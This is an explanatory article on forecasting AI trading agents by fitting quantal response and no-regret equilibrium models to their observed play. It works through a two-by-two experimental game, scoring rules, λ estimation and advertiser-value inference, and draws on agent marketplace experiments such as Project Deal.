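# Predicting other AI agents by fitting quantal response and regret-based equilibrium models to their observed play

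## What does it mean to predict an AI agent by fitting an equilibrium to its actions?

Fitting an equilibrium model is a way to use a record of past actions to forecast how participants in a market, auction or negotiation will act. The forecaster treats the recorded actions as moves in a game, assumes the players have settled into some kind of equilibrium, and adjusts the model's unknown numbers until the equilibrium matches the record. Economists developed these techniques for people, mainly bidders in auctions and volunteers in laboratories. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that bid, bargain and buy for a person or firm. When agents with different owners deal with each other, each owner has a reason to want such a forecast.

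### A market run by agents

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, set up a small classifieds market among its staff in San Francisco. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's answers shaped their agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

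In one sale in such a market, a seller's agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The channel showed these prices but not the lowest price the seller's agent would have taken. The participants also did not know which model was acting for whom, which mattered to the price. In another run of the same market, with a smaller Claude model acting for the seller, the same bike went to the same buyer for $38.

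Logs can be tidier than this. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents and businesses' agents have five kinds of action: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. The market's operator can record every action, whereas a single business would ordinarily have only its own conversations. A customer's agent starts without knowing which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and a business's agent does not know the customer's budget or preferences.

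An agent's actions are recorded, but its motives are not. The agent's goals may also differ from its owner's. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, each agent had a five-minute chat with its owner to learn the owner's taste. The agent's ranking of ten books then agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A rival who studies an agent's trades can therefore learn about the goals the agent acts on, but these may poorly match what the owner wants.

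### A game with two players and two actions

In the technical sense, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a number, called a payoff, that each player receives for every combination of actions. If the bike's owner would have accepted $50, selling it for $65 might give the owner a payoff of 15.

Free-text haggling is an enormous game, so the ideas are easier to follow in a tiny one, such as Game 1 from the experiments that the economists Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008. The two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

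| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

The two payoffs always add up to 18, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Up is a gamble for Row because it earns one point more than Down if Column plays Left, but ten points less if Column plays Right. Right is a gamble for Column because it earns one point less than Left if Row plays Down, but ten points more if Row plays Up.

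A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random with given probabilities, such as Left with probability 0.68 and Right with probability 0.32. A best response is a strategy that earns the most on average, given the other players' strategies. Against that mixture, Up earns Row an average of 0.68 × 10 = 6.80 per round and Down earns 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32, so Row's best response is Down.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In Game 1 no single cell qualifies. From Up-Left, Column would rather switch to Right; from Up-Right, Row would switch to Down; from Down-Right, Column would switch to Left; and from Down-Left, Row would go back to Up. Both players therefore have to randomise, and a player is willing to randomise only when both actions earn the same. If Column plays Left with probability p, Row is indifferent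 when

10p = 9p + 10(1 − p),

which gives p = 10/11, or 0.909. If Row plays Up with probability q, Column is indifferent when

8q + 9(1 − q) = 18q + 8(1 − q),

which gives q = 1/11, or 0.091. Column's probabilities thus depend on Row's payoffs, and Row's on Column's, a feature of mixed equilibria that many people find odd at first.

Selten and Chmura paid people to play this game. Each session had four Row players and four Column players, who all knew the payoffs. In each of 200 periods, they played a randomly drawn opponent and then saw the result. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) reports the average frequencies from one session.

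| | Nash prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Left | 0.083 | 0.07 |
| Up-Right | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Down-Left | 0.826 | 0.61 |
| Down-Right | 0.083 | 0.28 |
| Up, in total | 0.091 | 0.11 |
| Left, in total | 0.909 | 0.68 |

The Nash prediction is close for Row and far off for Column.

Regret helps explain why the equilibrium prediction missed. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned, on average, with the best single fixed action in hindsight, if the others had played exactly as they did. Row earned 8.99 per round in this session and would have earned 9.32 by always playing Down, a regret of 0.33. Column earned 9.01 and would have earned 9.10 by always playing Right, a regret of only 0.09. The Column players were therefore giving up only about 1% of their earnings, even though their rate of Left was 23 percentage points away from equilibrium. When so little is at stake,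 payoffs influence behaviour only weakly, and a model that assumes exact best responses will misjudge the frequencies. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) relaxes that assumption by having players choose better actions more often but not always. Methods that assume only low regret also relax it.

All equilibrium fits also assume that play is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities do not change over time. A Column player who plays Left 90% of the time for 100 periods and 46% for the next 100 is not stationary, even though the average is the same as for a stationary player who chooses Left with probability 0.68 in every period. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, points out that the equilibrium models from behavioural economics share this assumption with Nash equilibrium, although they describe the stationary state differently.

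### Three things called prediction

Researchers can use a fitted equilibrium to recover an agent's payoffs, describe its average play, or predict its next move. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Take the recovery of payoffs. Suppose an observer knows everything about Game 1 except what Row earns from Up-Left. If the players are in a Nash equilibrium, the missing number x must leave Row indifferent when Column plays Left 68% of the time:

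0.68x = 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10.

That gives x ≈ 13.7, but the true payoff is 10. The algebra is correct but the assumption about behaviour is wrong, so the error in the frequencies becomes an error in the payoff. Nisan and Noti could measure this error because the experimenters had set the payoffs. Noti observes that the true values are unknown in field data, so the error can't be measured there. A rival trader studying the sale of the bike would have the same problem.

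Describing average play is the reverse task, in which the payoffs are known and the model has to reproduce how often each action occurred. Noti reports that Selten and Chmura found four behavioural equilibrium models, including QRE, did this better than Nash equilibrium across their twelve games. Economists usually call this prediction, even when they fit the model's parameter to the same data they use to score it. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, use the word more carefully. They compared equilibrium models on the same twelve games, adding 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models to the human data, and they state that their scores measure fit to the observed play, not performance on new play.

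A forecast of the next move, such as whether the seller's agent will take $60 now or hold out, must be made before the move. The forecaster may use anything in the log so far, including the order of events. We can't test this kind of forecast on the session in the table, because Nisan and Noti had each player's totals over 200 periods but not the sequence of moves.

Predicting a language model's next move can be very different from knowing its payoffs. In the simulated market, Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested had a severe bias towards the first proposal it received, which made speed of response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as quality. A forecaster who knew about this bias could probably predict many purchases without knowing anything about the customers' preferences. An economist who treated the same purchases as considered choices would wrongly infer that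 the customers preferred what the fastest sellers offered.

### Scoring a forecast

Next-move forecasts are usually scored by held-out log-likelihood, which is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each move in data not used to fit it. Scores closer to zero are better. If the model gives Left a probability of 0.68, it scores ln 0.68 = −0.386 when Column plays Left and ln 0.32 = −1.139 when Column plays Right. If Column plays Left in 68 of 100 new moves, the average score is −0.627. A forecast that gives each of the two actions a probability of 0.5 always scores −0.693.

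On those same 100 moves, the Nash forecast of 0.909 scores −0.832, worse than a coin-flip forecast. It scores slightly better than a forecast of 0.68 on each Left, but much worse on each of the 32 Rights, to which it gave a probability of only 0.091. The Nash forecast does well for Row. With 11 Ups in 100 new moves, it scores −0.349, against −0.347 for a forecast with exactly the right rate.

The 0.68 forecast comes from the constant-rate baseline, which sets the probability of each action to the fraction of past moves in which the agent chose it. This requires only a count, with no payoffs or assumption about rationality. In practice, forecasters add a small number to every count, because an action given zero probability would score minus infinity if it occurred. An equilibrium model that cannot beat this baseline on new moves does not improve the forecast, even if it fits past moves well.

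The main reason to use equilibrium is that the baseline, a count of past moves, can't reflect a change in payoffs until moves made after the change appear in the log. Suppose someone raises Row's payoff for Up-Left from 10 to 13 and leaves Column's payoffs alone. The count still gives 0.68 for Left, while the Nash prediction immediately falls from 0.909 to 10/14, or 0.714, though that may be wrong.

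For average play, researchers commonly use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far a predicted distribution lies from the observed one. For each outcome one multiplies the observed frequency by the logarithm of observed over predicted, and then adds up the results. A perfect match gives zero. For the session above, with the Nash prediction, the four terms are

0.07 ln(0.07/0.083) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.008) + 0.61 ln(0.61/0.826) + 0.28 ln(0.28/0.083) ≈ 0.208,

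using unrounded predictions. Nearly all of it comes from Column: the difference between the two scores for Column's moves, −0.627 and −0.832, is already 0.205. Averaging over all the sessions of Game 1, Zhao and colleagues get 0.191 for Nash equilibrium and 0.018 for a fitted QRE.

That is a large improvement in describing average play, but it helps little in predicting the next move, because an average discards the order of moves. For example, if a Column agent endlessly repeats Left, Left, Right, a model that gives Left a probability of two thirds has a KL divergence of zero from its average play. Yet the model averages −0.637 per new move, barely better than a coin flip. A predictor that recognizes the cycle can score almost zero, which is the best possible score.

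Drift lowers the score more. The Column player who plays Left 90% of the time in the first 100 periods and 46% in the second 100 has the same overall rate as in the table, 0.68. A constant-rate forecast fitted to the first half scores −1.292 on the second half. Even a forecast that used the overall rate, which isn't known until the session ends, would score −0.793 there, still worse than the coin.

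Averages can also hide differences between players. The 0.68 in the table pools four people. If two of them always played Left and the other two played it 36% of the time, the pooled rate would be the same. A forecaster who used that rate for all four would score −0.627, and one who kept a separate count for each would score −0.327. The same problem can arise in markets of AI agents. In two of the four runs of Project Deal, participants were randomly assigned either the larger or the smaller Claude model, and Anthropic estimates that the larger one sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. A model fitted to all the sellers at once would describe an average seller, which may not match any actual seller in the market.

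## How is a quantal response equilibrium fitted to observed play?

The Column players in Game 1 strayed far from the Nash prediction but lost little payoff by doing so. A quantal response equilibrium allows for such behaviour because players in it make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied to games the statistical models that economists use for individual choices, such as a commuter's choice of route. The usual version has one free parameter, the precision λ. Fitting the model means finding the λ whose equilibrium is closest to the recorded play.

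### From payoffs to probabilities

Suppose Row is comparing Up and Down, which have expected payoffs π_U and π_D. Row doesn't act on these exactly. Instead, a random error shifts each one, and Row picks whichever action then looks better, so Row compares π_U + ε_U/λ with π_D + ε_D/λ. The errors could be miscalculations, or they could be things Row cares about that the payoff table leaves out. Row chooses Up when

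ε_D − ε_U < λ(π_U − π_D).

To turn this into a probability we need a distribution for the errors. The standard choice is to draw them independently from the same extreme value distribution, for which the probability that ε is below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Fix ε_U at t. The chance that ε_D is less than t + x is then exp(−e^(−(t+x))). Averaging over all values of t, and writing s for e^(−t), gives

P(ε_D − ε_U < x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s·e^(−x)) e^(−s) ds = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

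Setting x = λ(π_U − π_D) produces the logit rule:

P(Up) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(π_U − π_D))) = e^(λπ_U) / (e^(λπ_U) + e^(λπ_D)).

With more than two actions, the denominator has one such term per action. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different S-shaped curve, called probit.

The odds of choosing one action over another are e^(λ × payoff gap). If λ is 1.05, an action that pays one point more than the alternative is about 2.9 times as likely to be chosen, and one that pays three points more is about 23 times as likely. If λ is zero, the player picks uniformly at random. As λ grows, the rule approaches an exact best response.

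### Solving for the equilibrium

The logit rule doesn't yet give a forecast, because Row's expected payoffs depend on Column's probabilities and Column's depend on Row's. In a QRE, each player's probabilities are the logit response to the other's. Let q be the probability of Up and p the probability of Left. In Game 1, Up pays 11p − 10 more than Down, and Left pays 1 − 11q more than Right. The equilibrium must therefore satisfy

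q = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(11p − 10))) and p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(1 − 11q))).

A pair that satisfies both equations is a fixed point, meaning that putting it into the equations returns the same pair. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists and that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors shrink to zero.

The equations have no simple algebraic solution, so we solve them by trial and error. Suppose λ is 1.05 and our first guess is that Row plays Up with probability 0.05. Column responds by playing Left with probability 0.616, and Row responds to that by playing Up with probability 0.033, so the guess was too high. A guess of 0.04 produces 0.044, so it was too low. Trying values between the two guesses gives a probability of 0.042 for Up and 0.638 for Left.

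Skipping the narrowing and feeding each answer back in as the next guess fails in this game. Starting from 0.050, the successive values of Up are 0.033, 0.054 and 0.029, each further from the solution than the last. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016), a tutorial on fitting QRE with the Gambit software, warns against this kind of iteration. Gambit instead starts at λ = 0, where everyone plays uniformly, and follows the equilibrium in small steps as λ rises. Following this path also determines which equilibrium to use when a game has several at the same λ.

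The table below shows the path for Game 1. The last row is the average that *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) reports for all twelve groups that played the game.

| λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.512 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 1.05 | 0.042 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.762 |
| 8.84 | 0.070 | 0.882 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Observed, all groups | 0.079 | 0.690 |

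A poor search for λ can make QRE look like a bad theory. Selten and Chmura originally published 8.84 as the best single λ for all twelve of their games, which made QRE look almost as bad as Nash equilibrium. The best value, judged by squared distance from the observed frequencies, is 1.05. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *A Correction and Re-Examination of "Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 x 2 Games"*, found computational errors in the original analysis. After correcting them, they concluded that Nash fits clearly worst and that QRE and the three other behavioural models do about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but still read the results as favouring two of the other models over QRE.

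At λ = 1.05, QRE predicts Column's play much better than Nash does, but Row's play worse. Against the average of all groups, its error for Left is 5 percentage points, compared with 22 for Nash, but its error for Up is nearly 4 points, compared with about 1. The pattern is the same in the single session discussed earlier, where the frequencies were 0.11 for Up and 0.68 for Left. The average log score there for Column's moves is −0.631 under QRE and −0.832 under Nash, while for Row's moves it is −0.387 under QRE and −0.349 under Nash. The constant-rate baseline necessarily beats both models for both players because it is set to the same frequencies on which we score it.

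The two errors are connected because Left gives Column a higher expected payoff than Right only if Row plays Up less than 1/11 of the time (9.1%). A logit QRE can therefore have Column favouring Left only if it also has Row playing Up less often than that. In this session Row played Up 11% of the time, which made Left slightly worse than Right. Column still chose Left 68% of the time, so no value of λ reproduces both frequencies.

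### Two ways to estimate λ

The standard method is maximum likelihood with the equilibrium solved at every step:

1. Count how often each player took each action.
2. Pick a value of λ and solve for the equilibrium probabilities.
3. Multiply each count by the log of the matching probability, and add up the results.
4. Repeat for other values of λ and keep the one with the highest total.

For the single session, this gives λ ≈ 0.93, with predicted probabilities of 0.046 for Up and 0.613 for Left. The likelihood is rather flat near this value, and raising λ to 1.05 lowers the average score per pair of moves by less than 0.001.

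Repeatedly solving for an equilibrium becomes slow in large games. Turocy put the practical limit at perhaps 100 strategies in total across all players. The alternative, which Turocy traces to a 2005 paper by Bajari and Hortaçsu, computes each action's expected payoff from how often the opponents played each of their actions, then chooses the λ for which the logit rule best matches the player's own choices. This replaces equilibrium solving with an ordinary one-parameter regression, which is fast even with thousands of actions.

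The first method assumes that each player responds to the opponent's play as the model predicts it, while the second assumes that each player responds to the opponent's observed play. If the agents are in a QRE and the record is long, predicted and observed play are nearly the same, and so are the two methods' estimates. The estimates differ when the record is short or when the play isn't close to any QRE.

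Our session is an example of the latter. Given Column's actual frequencies, Down was 2.52 points better than Up for Row, and Row's choices alone imply a λ of 0.83. Given Row's actual frequencies, Right was 0.21 points better than Left for Column, but Column mostly played Left, so Column's choices alone imply a negative λ. Fitting one λ to both players gives 0.76. With that λ, the logit rule predicts a probability of 0.128 for Up, which is close to Row's actual frequency, and 0.460 for Left, which is far below Column's.

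Turocy compared the methods on data from an experiment in which Jack Ochs had subjects play matching pennies with lopsided payoffs, a game McKelvey and Palfrey had also used.

| Periods | λ, equilibrium solved | λ, observed frequencies plugged in |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | about 1,000,000 | 0 |

For the last four periods, the equilibrium method estimates perfect rationality and the shortcut estimates pure noise. The first player chose the better action only 45.5% of the time, and the second only 28.5%. Since both leaned towards the worse action, the shortcut fits best at λ = 0. The equilibrium method only selects the point on the path nearest to the observed frequencies, which happens to be the Nash equilibrium, where those rates would be 50% and 20%. I wouldn't read either estimate as a description of how these people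 chose.

A forecaster should probably compute both numbers, since a large gap between them is a cheap warning that the model is wrong.

Short records give imprecise estimates of λ even when the model is right. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each from a QRE with λ = 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50 and the shortcut's averaged 1.35, with the shortcut giving the lower figure in roughly 86 or more of the 100 data sets. This bias is small compared with the scatter. Both sets of estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.78, and the equilibrium method's ranged from 0 to 5.2.

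The shortcut also helps someone watching a rival's agent, because it requires only that agent's payoffs and everyone's actions. But forecasting play after the game changes still means solving for the equilibrium, which requires everyone's payoffs.

With λ = 1.05, raising Row's payoff for Up-Left from 10 to 13, the change considered earlier, lowers the QRE forecast for Left from 0.638 to 0.544 and raises the forecast for Up from 0.042 to 0.076. Nash equilibrium also predicts a fall in Left, but no change in Up. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe experiments with a similar game in which people chose an action more often when its own payoff was higher, as QRE predicts.

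### Running the model backwards

The plug-in method also works in reverse, to recover an unknown payoff from known frequencies. Noti derives the formula for two-by-two games. If x is Row's unknown payoff for Up-Left, then the logit rule requires Up's advantage over Down to equal ln(q/(1 − q))/λ. In our session, with λ = 1.05,

0.68x − 9.32 = ln(0.11/0.89)/1.05 = −1.99,

which gives x ≈ 10.8. The true payoff is 10, and the Nash method gave 13.7.

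The QRE method does worse than the Nash method on Column's payoff for Up-Left. The true value is 8, and the QRE method gives 16.4 while the Nash method gives 9.9. Because Row seldom plays Up, this payoff has little effect on Column's average, so a modest error in the average produces a large error in the estimated payoff. Over all 108 sessions and all eight payoffs in each game, Noti found that QRE estimates were often very close but sometimes badly wrong, with a root mean squared error of 2.82 points, compared with 3.41 for Nash.

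Noti also made these tests easier for QRE by using λ = 1.05, which comes from the same experiments with all the payoffs known. Someone studying a stranger's agent has no such number and can't estimate both λ and the payoff from the frequencies, because different pairs of values fit Row's behaviour perfectly. For example, the estimate of Row's payoff would be 7.6 with λ = 0.5 and 12.2 with λ = 2.

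### What λ measures

Since λ multiplies a payoff and the product has no units, the units of λ are one over payoff. Selten and Chmura paid 1.6 euro cents per point, so a λ of 1.05 per point equals 0.66 per euro cent. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs from old experiments to 1982 US cents for this reason. λ can be compared between two agents only if their payoffs are on the same scale.

Doubling all payoffs while holding λ fixed has the same effect on the forecast as doubling λ, but it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. The model therefore assumes that an agent favors higher-payoff actions more strongly when the stakes double, which may not be true of the agent being predicted. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs has no effect, because the logit rule depends only on payoff differences.

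A low λ can have several causes, although λ is often called a measure of rationality. The agent may be careless, or it may be choosing carefully for reasons that the payoff table leaves out. The record may also mix several agents that each behave consistently but differently.

Language models add a further cause. A language model writes by giving a score to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then drawing one at random. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the draw, so a lower temperature makes the top choice more likely. Suppose that an agent names its action in a single token, and that the scores of two actions differ by κ times the difference in their payoffs. At temperature T, the model picks between them by the logit rule with

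λ = κ/T.

Halving the temperature doubles λ, even though the model's assessment of the game hasn't changed. From a log of actions, one can estimate only the ratio of the model's payoff sensitivity to its temperature, not each separately. If the agent reasons at length before acting, temperature affects every step of the reasoning and the relation is no longer this simple, but the two are still hard to separate. So a λ fitted to a language model, as in the data of Zhao and colleagues, describes the model together with its settings, and an owner can change it without retraining the model.

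In some games, λ cannot be estimated from observed play. In ordinary matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. When each plays heads half the time, both actions have the same expected payoff, and the logit rule gives 50% whatever λ is. A careful player and a random one therefore produce the same frequencies, however many rounds are observed. Estimating λ requires a game in which different values predict different behaviour, which is one reason researchers use lopsided games such as Game 1.

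### Can the model fit anything?

The most serious objection to QRE comes from *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007), which proves that if the analyst can choose the error distribution freely, QRE can match any frequencies in any single game exactly, provided every action is sometimes played. This holds even if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must be identically distributed but may be correlated. QRE starts to rule out some frequencies only when the errors must be both independent and identically distributed.

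Their method is easy to apply to our session, which no logit QRE can match. Column played Left 68% of the time although Right was 0.21 points better. We set the error on Left to +0.30 with probability 0.68 and −0.6375 with probability 0.32, which averages to zero, and put no error on Right. Left then looks better by 0.09 points exactly 68% of the time. For Row, we set the error on Up to +3 with probability 0.11 and about −0.37 otherwise. The error exceeds Up's 2.52-point disadvantage exactly 11% of the time. This fits the observed frequencies perfectly, and we could have fitted any others equally well.

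A good fit in one game is therefore no evidence for QRE in this general form. Haile and colleagues also point out that if every payoff table is compatible with every pattern of play, an observer can't infer anything about the payoffs from play in a single game.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) by placing four conditions on the responses instead of restricting the errors. Every action has positive probability. Probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs. If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, that action becomes more likely. Within a game, an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff. The logit rule meets all four conditions, as does any other rule derived from independent and identically distributed errors of the usual kind.

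The last condition alone rules out most combinations of frequencies in Game 1. Column may play Left more than half the time only if Row plays Up less than 1/11 of the time, and less than half the time only if Row plays Up more often than that. Applying the same condition to Row as well leaves about 24% of all possible combinations. The average of the twelve groups is inside this region, and our session is outside it. The logit form is far stricter, since it allows only the curve traced in the table above.

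How much behavior the model rules out depends on the game, though. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, Goeree and colleagues concede in their 2018 primer that QRE can explain any cooperation rate below one half. Haile and colleagues recommend working out the range of possible equilibria before treating a good fit as evidence for the model, which seems like good advice.

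They also note that identical, independent errors are not always plausible. Suppose an agent is equally inclined to accept or reject an offer, so the logit rule gives each a 50% chance. If the forecaster lists two ways of wording the acceptance as separate actions, the rule gives each of the three actions a one-third chance, and the forecast chance of acceptance rises to 67%. When agents bargain in free text, someone has to decide what counts as an action, and under the logit rule that decision affects the forecast.

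A better test is to hold the error distribution fixed and change the game. QRE does well in one such test, the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one person pays a cost. When the cost is a quarter of the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers in the symmetric Nash equilibrium rises from 12.5% in groups of three to 22% in groups of twelve. Under QRE with any fixed λ, this chance goes to zero as groups become large, because each person always has some chance of volunteering by mistake. In the experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe, groups with no volunteer became steadily less common as group size rose from three to twelve.

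Games 1 and 7 in Selten and Chmura's data are a harder test, because QRE predicts the same play in both. Game 7 is Game 1 with a constant added to both of Row's payoffs under Right and to both of Column's payoffs under Up, which leaves the payoff differences in the logit rule unchanged. But the frequency of Up rose from 0.079 in Game 1 to 0.141 in Game 7, and that of Left fell from 0.690 to 0.564. Row's change is in the wrong direction, because at these frequencies Up was 2.4 points worse than Down in Game 1 and 3.8 points worse in Game 7. Column favoured Left in Game 7 although Right had the higher payoff, which breaks the last of the four conditions. One possible reason is that Game 7 isn't constant-sum, so players can gain by cooperating. Another is that play changed over the 200 periods, since averages can break the condition even if behaviour at each moment satisfies it.

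λ also does not carry over reliably from one set of games to another. Selten and colleagues point out that the estimates in Brunner, Camerer and Goeree's reanalysis range from 0 to 3.62 across data sets, even though all of those games had just two players with two actions each. A forecaster who fits λ in one market and uses it in another is assuming that λ stays the same, which it did not in these experiments.

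## What can be inferred from the assumption that an agent has low regret?

To fit a QRE, a forecaster must assume a particular distribution of mistakes and a λ that may not hold in the next market. A weaker assumption is that the agent has low regret over a long run of play, however it chooses its actions. Many kinds of behaviour satisfy this assumption, so it suits an unfamiliar agent but often leaves the agent's payoffs and future moves uncertain.

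### External regret and swap regret

Suppose an agent plays T rounds. In round t it takes action aᵗ, the other players take actions oᵗ, and the agent earns u(aᵗ, oᵗ). Its external regret is

max over b of (1/T) Σₜ [u(b, oᵗ) − u(aᵗ, oᵗ)],

where b is one action played in every round. This is the regret used so far. Swap regret allows the replacement to depend on the action it replaces:

max over f of (1/T) Σₜ [u(f(aᵗ), oᵗ) − u(aᵗ, oᵗ)],

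where f is a rule such as "replace every Up with Down and leave every Down alone". Always playing b is one such rule, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

In the Game 1 session, Row earned 8.99 and would have earned 9.32 by always playing Down, so its external regret was 0.33. Column earned 9.01 and would have earned 9.10 by always playing Right, so its external regret was 0.09. Each player's swap regret equals its external regret, because Row could have gained only by replacing Up with Down, and Column only by replacing Left with Right.

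In a version of rock-paper-scissors from the review article *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), players can have swap regret without having external regret. A win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Each averages zero. Always playing rock would also average zero, and always playing paper or scissors would do worse because of the ties, so neither player has any external regret. But a player who replaced every paper with rock would win every round, so each has a swap regret of 1.

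### What low regret implies about play

If every player has low regret, their play is close to an equilibrium whose type depends on the type of regret. Suppose one round is drawn at random from the log and each player is told only its own action in that round. If nobody has swap regret, no player could gain by switching after hearing its action, and the logged frequencies of joint actions form a correlated equilibrium. If nobody has external regret, no player could gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing anything, and the frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition. Hartline shows that the converse also holds, because the same inequalities define each equilibrium and the corresponding absence of regret. When regrets are small but not zero, the equilibrium conditions hold to within the same small amounts.

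Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both conditions, but Nash equilibrium also requires players to randomise independently. Low regret requires neither independent randomisation nor stationary play. If both players in the modified rock-paper-scissors keep choosing the best response to the opponent's last move, starting from rock against scissors, they cycle for ever through the six combinations that aren't ties. Their average play is a correlated equilibrium, with no swap regret, even though every move is predictable.

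Low regret is also easier for an agent to achieve than Nash equilibrium. No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game, and computer scientists have strong reasons to think none exists. But simple learning rules guarantee that an agent's average regret goes to zero whatever the other players do. Agents that follow such rules are called no-regret learners. One rule, exponential weights, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected average regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For Row, with two actions and payoffs up to 10, this bound is 1.18 after 200 rounds. The people in the session did much better, with a regret of 0.33. The bound takes about 2,500 rounds to fall that low.

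In Game 1, low regret lets us infer much more about Row's play than about Column's. The payoffs in each cell add up to 18, so the two players' regrets add up to the best fixed payoff for Row plus the best fixed payoff for Column, minus 18. In the session that is 9.32 + 9.10 − 18 = 0.42, about 2% of what the players share each round. The total is zero only at the Nash frequencies, 1/11 for Up and 10/11 for Left. But if we allow a total of 0.42, Left can have any frequency from 49% to 95%, while Up must stay between 0 and 13%.

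Longer play need not narrow the range to a point. In *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) extend the equivalence to agents with private information, such as sellers who know only their own costs. They prove that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but note that it may never settle on one of them.

Some successful agents have high regret. Suppose two agents earn 3 each by cooperating, and either could earn 5 by defecting while the other cooperates. If each cooperates only because the other would retaliate, each has a regret of 2 per round, because regret is calculated with the other's moves held fixed. Nisan and Noti acknowledge that their method assumes players are good enough to learn but not so good that they sustain such agreements.

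### Every value that fits the bids

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used low regret to infer how much advertisers value a click. Search engines sell advert positions beside their results in a generalised second-price auction. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, the engine weights each bid by a score for that advertiser and ranks the weighted bids, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. An advertiser that values a click at v receives a payoff of v times its number of clicks, minus its total payment.

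Compare the bids an advertiser actually made with some fixed bid b. Let ΔP(b) be the number of extra clicks b would have brought and ΔC(b) the extra cost, either of which can be negative. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if

v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε for every possible b.

The rationalizable set contains every pair (v, ε) that satisfies all of these inequalities. It shows which values v are possible at each level of regret ε, rather than identifying a single value.

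Suppose a higher bid would have brought the advertiser 20 more clicks a day for $90 more, and a lower bid would have lost 30 clicks and saved $90. If the advertiser has no regret, it must value a click at between $3.00 and $4.50. If it valued a click at less than that, it would have done better with the lower bid, and if it valued a click at more, with the higher bid. If we allow a regret of up to $30 a day, the range widens to between $2.00 and $6.00.

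Sometimes no value per click is consistent with zero regret. Suppose instead that the higher bid would have brought the 20 clicks for only $60 more, while the lower bid would have saved $120. For the advertiser to have no regret, a click would have to be worth at most $3 and at least $4, which is impossible. This can happen when an advertiser changes its bids during the week, since it may pay more for its clicks than a steady bidder would. The smallest regret that makes the bids consistent is $12 a day, and the only value per click that fits with that regret is $3.60.

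The set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On a chart of v against ε, each alternative bid rules out everything on one side of a straight line, and what remains after any number of such cuts is convex. The possible values at each level of regret therefore form a single interval, which a computer can find by checking the alternative bids one at a time. The cuts are straight because the advertiser's payoff is linear in v. In other games the set can have any shape.

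To apply the method, a search engine has to work out what each alternative bid would have earned. It can do this by rerunning a sample of past auctions, since there are usually too many to rerun them all. Nekipelov and colleagues show that with a sample of N auctions, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3), provided that the relation between extra clicks and extra cost has no sudden jumps. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes somewhat more than a thousand times as many auctions. An earlier method that assumed Nash equilibrium had an error of order N^(−1/3), so assuming only low regret requires hardly any more data. The method also requires everyone's bids and scores, which the search engine knows but a rival advertiser ordinarily doesn't.

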